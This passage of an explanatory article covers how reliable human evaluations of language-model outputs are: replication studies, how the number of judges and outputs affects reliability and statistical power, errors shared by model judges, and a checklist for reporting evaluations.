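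Mei and colleagues also checked the papers for 20 items that would help another team understand or repeat the work, such as the judges' instructions and how the researchers settled disagreements. The median paper reported 7, even though they counted vague mentions. They had expected most papers to report 15 or 16.

Medical studies look similar. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. Of these, 47 used five or fewer judges, including 22 that used only one or two. The most common methods were five-point scales (24 studies) and rubrics the researchers wrote themselves (23). Only two studies relied mainly on an established instrument such as DISCERN, and two on a checklist, though some of the 14 that combined methods also used these.

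Studies often used the same word to mean different things. "Usefulness" could mean that an answer was relevant, complete or clear, and five studies didn't define their criteria at all. So 4 out of 5 for usefulness in one study may not be comparable to the same score in another. Some studies also asked clinicians whether patients would understand an answer, which patients are better placed to judge.

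### Do results hold when someone repeats the study?

A panel's small size would matter less if other panels reached the same conclusions. To test this, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for experiments they could repeat. After excluding very expensive studies and those that needed specialists such as doctors, they had 116 candidate papers from 2018 to 2022 in which people had judged language systems.

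Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat the work. The researchers wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many couldn't help, most often because they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. After this, 20 papers had enough detail for the next stage. The researchers chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in all but one. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the problems they met, including reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and manual intervention while an experiment was running.

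Most of these papers predate current chatbots, but the gaps that Mei and colleagues found in newer papers suggest that repeating recent work would also be hard.

Laboratories have since repeated some experiments with the original researchers' help. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repeats of six experiments. The last column shows how many pairs of systems finished in the same order as in the original:

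| What people judged | Judges in each repeat | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| The best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two paraphrases was closer to the original meaning | 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| How readable questions and answers were, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| The better of two summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
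| Whether a definition contained an error | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The full ranking stayed the same in five of the eight repeats, and 29 of the 41 pairs (71%) kept their order. One of the five matching repeats compared only two systems, so its ranking had a 50% chance of matching by luck. These results are still better than those of the older repeats that Belz and colleagues reviewed, in which no experiment kept its whole ranking.

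Arvan and Parde, in *ReproHum*, carried out one of the two successful repeats with paraphrases. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0669-08*, closely repeated the experiment on rewritten sentences but got very different results. The system that came first in the original experiment, with 90 points out of 100, came last in the repeat, with 46.

The definitions experiment also gave a very different result when repeated. In the original, both judges found an error in 16% of one system's definitions. In the repeat, the figure for the same system was 57%. Judges had to check scientific facts, and with only two judges, one stricter checker can change the result a great deal.

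Scores can change when an experiment is repeated, even if the ranking stays the same. In the repeat of the readability experiment, the average for the reference questions and answers fell from 4.95 to 4.38, and the averages for two systems fell from 4.71 to 3.85 and from 4.08 to 3.14. With a pass mark of 4, all three would have passed the first time, but only the reference questions and answers would have passed the second time.

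Across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that repeated scores tended to be closer to the originals when there were more judges and when the task was simple. Comparisons also repeated somewhat better than direct scores. These are only tendencies, because the experiments differed in many ways. A researcher can easily hire 120 people to compare short paraphrases but not to check scientific definitions, so results that seem to improve with more judges may actually improve because the task is easier.

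### What averaging several judges does

In Yu and colleagues' kidney-disease study, averaging five judges' scores raised the reliability of accuracy scores from 0.647 for a single judge to 0.90. A reliability of 0.647 means that 64.7% of the variation in scores came from real differences between outputs and the rest from random error.

When five judges score each output independently, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average error falls to a fifth, or about 0.071. The real differences stay the same, so the reliability of the average is

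0.647 / (0.647 + 0.071) ≈ 0.90

The Spearman–Brown formula, the reverse of the one that gave PDSQI-9's single-judge reliability, leads to the same result directly. If *r* is the reliability of one judge and *k* is the number of judges, then

reliability of the average = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With five judges, this is 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588, which is again about 0.90. The second row of this table uses the kidney study's figure, and the others show harder and easier tasks:

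| One judge | Two judges | Three judges | Five judges | Ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.647 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Each additional judge improves reliability less than the one before. The usual panel of three is adequate when a single judge is already fairly reliable, but when a single judge's reliability (*r*) is 0.30, a panel needs 21 judges to reach 0.90. Improving the question or training the judges may then be cheaper than hiring 18 more people.

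#### Mistakes that judges share

The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If every member of the charity's staff scores long summaries half a point too high, averaging five scores won't remove the extra half point. Worse, because all the judges share this bias, it counts as a real difference between summaries in the reliability figure.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model judges' conclusions with people's votes on 23 pairs of AI systems. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each reached the human conclusion on 22 pairs, and both were wrong about the same one, so accepting only conclusions on which they agreed would have removed no errors. Agreement between judges from different companies did help on average, but not for these two judges.

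The same paper cites a result from Arena in which the unanimous choice of twelve model judges matched the visitor's vote only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from the visitors, since one person's vote is noisy, but the judges' agreement was still much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent judges would be.

This also limits a check that Belz and colleagues tried. When a repeat contradicted the original experiment, they had several models do the judging as well. For the definitions, the models' ranking matched the original, which makes the original result somewhat more credible, but less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

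Choosing judges with different backgrounds can make shared errors less likely.

### How many outputs?

Suppose the charity uses pairwise comparison to find out which of two models writes better summaries. If the models are equally good, each should win 50% of the time, but one can easily win 60% of a short run of comparisons by luck.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. If the better model's true win rate is *p*, the number of independent comparisons needed, without ties, is roughly

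(0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 0.98 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives about 780:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 50 |

Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The time they take depends on the outputs. Popp and colleagues' judges took 13 seconds per choice on short texts, so 780 comparisons would take less than three hours at that pace. GDPval's experts spent an hour or more on each comparison, so 780 would take one person about 20 working weeks.

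A study with the median of 170 outputs and one comparison per output would have about a 75% chance of detecting a 60% win rate, but only about a 25% chance of detecting 55%. Its result would be statistically significant only if the observed win rate were at least about 58%, so if the true rate were 55%, any study of this size that detected the difference would exaggerate it.

Designs differ, so these figures don't prove that the typical paper is too small. Judges may score the 170 outputs, and scores often carry more information than a choice between two outputs. But the outputs may also be divided among several models, leaving only a few dozen for each. Leaving out ties raises the number of comparisons needed. If a fifth of the charity's comparisons end in ties, it needs about 975 pairs instead of 780.

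When several people judge the same pair of summaries, they tend to vote alike, so their votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes. For example, if three people each judge 170 pairs and the correlation between their votes is 0.4, their 510 votes are worth about 510 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 283 independent votes.

#### Pass rates and rare errors

Comparing pass rates also takes large samples. When the charity applied the first version of its checklist, 80 of 100 summaries passed in January and 88 of 100 in June. With batches that small, the difference could easily be luck. The charity would need about 330 summaries in each batch for an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 80% to 88%.

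The lack of a significant difference also doesn't mean that two models are equally good. In the kidney study, the share of safe answers ranged from 83% for one chatbot to 93% for another, and with 42 questions per chatbot, the difference could have been due to chance. Yu and colleagues chose the 42 questions to cover the subject rather than through a power analysis, and they warn that the result doesn't show that the chatbots are equally safe.

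If a judge finds no dangerous errors in *n* randomly chosen outputs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 / *n*. After 170 summaries without one, the charity can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1.8% contain such an error, assuming the judge would have noticed it. At 1,000 summaries a year, that could still mean up to 18 with a dangerous error.

### More judges or more outputs?

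When comparing models on a fixed budget, it is usually better to score more outputs than to have more people score each one. If the charity can afford 300 judgements of one model's summaries, it could have one person score each of 300 summaries or three people score each of 100. Extra judges reduce only the effect of judges' errors, while extra summaries also reduce the effect of chance in which summaries are sampled. With the kidney study's reliability of 0.647, the margin of error for the model's average score would be about 50% wider with 100 summaries scored three times than with 300 scored once.

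However, one person shouldn't judge all 300, or the result may reflect her tastes. Several people should divide the work, each judging summaries from both models so that a strict judge affects the two equally. They should also all judge a small shared set, because otherwise nobody can measure how well they agree.

When the verdict on each output matters, adding judges is more useful than adding outputs. If the trustees are about to sign one agreement, a second careful reader of its summary helps them more than scores for 100 other summaries.

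### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result is trustworthy only if they know how the researchers obtained it. Belz and Thomson's Human Evaluation Datasheet, HEDS 3.0, is a standard form for recording this. Besides the number of judges and the responses open to them, it covers whether they assessed each output on its own merits, against the input or against outside facts. This shorter list combines some of its items with those that Mei and colleagues looked for and those that Belz and colleagues often found missing. The example is invented:

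| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| The question, its terms and the possible answers | "Which summary better prepares a trustee to decide?" First or second, no ties |
| What judges checked the outputs against | The full funding agreement |
| Which outputs, how many and why | Two models' summaries of 200 randomly chosen agreements, enough to detect a 60% win rate |
| Who the judges were, and their pay and training | Three grants officers, on their normal salary, who practised on ten other pairs |
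| How many judged each output | One per pair, but all three judged 40 of the pairs |
| What judges could see | No model names, and the summaries in random order |
| Agreement, and the number of outputs behind it | Kappa of 0.45 on the 40 shared pairs |
| How disagreements and exclusions were handled | The judge first assigned to the pair decided, and no pairs were left out |
| The result, with a margin of error | Model B won 118 of 200, or 59% (95% confidence interval 52% to 66%) |
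| Limitations | The judges were staff, not trustees |
| Where the files are | Instructions, summaries and every verdict in one shared folder |

All this fits in a paragraph, and Mei and colleagues print a sample about their own study. They report agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73% in the sample but 81% in their methods section, so somebody should also check the figures against the data.

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) suggests remedies including a pilot, more testing and pre-registration, which means publicly recording the plan before collecting any data. The charity doesn't need a public register, but it can fill in most of the table before judging starts. If it also records beforehand the win rate that would make it change models, nobody can adjust that standard after seeing which model is ahead.
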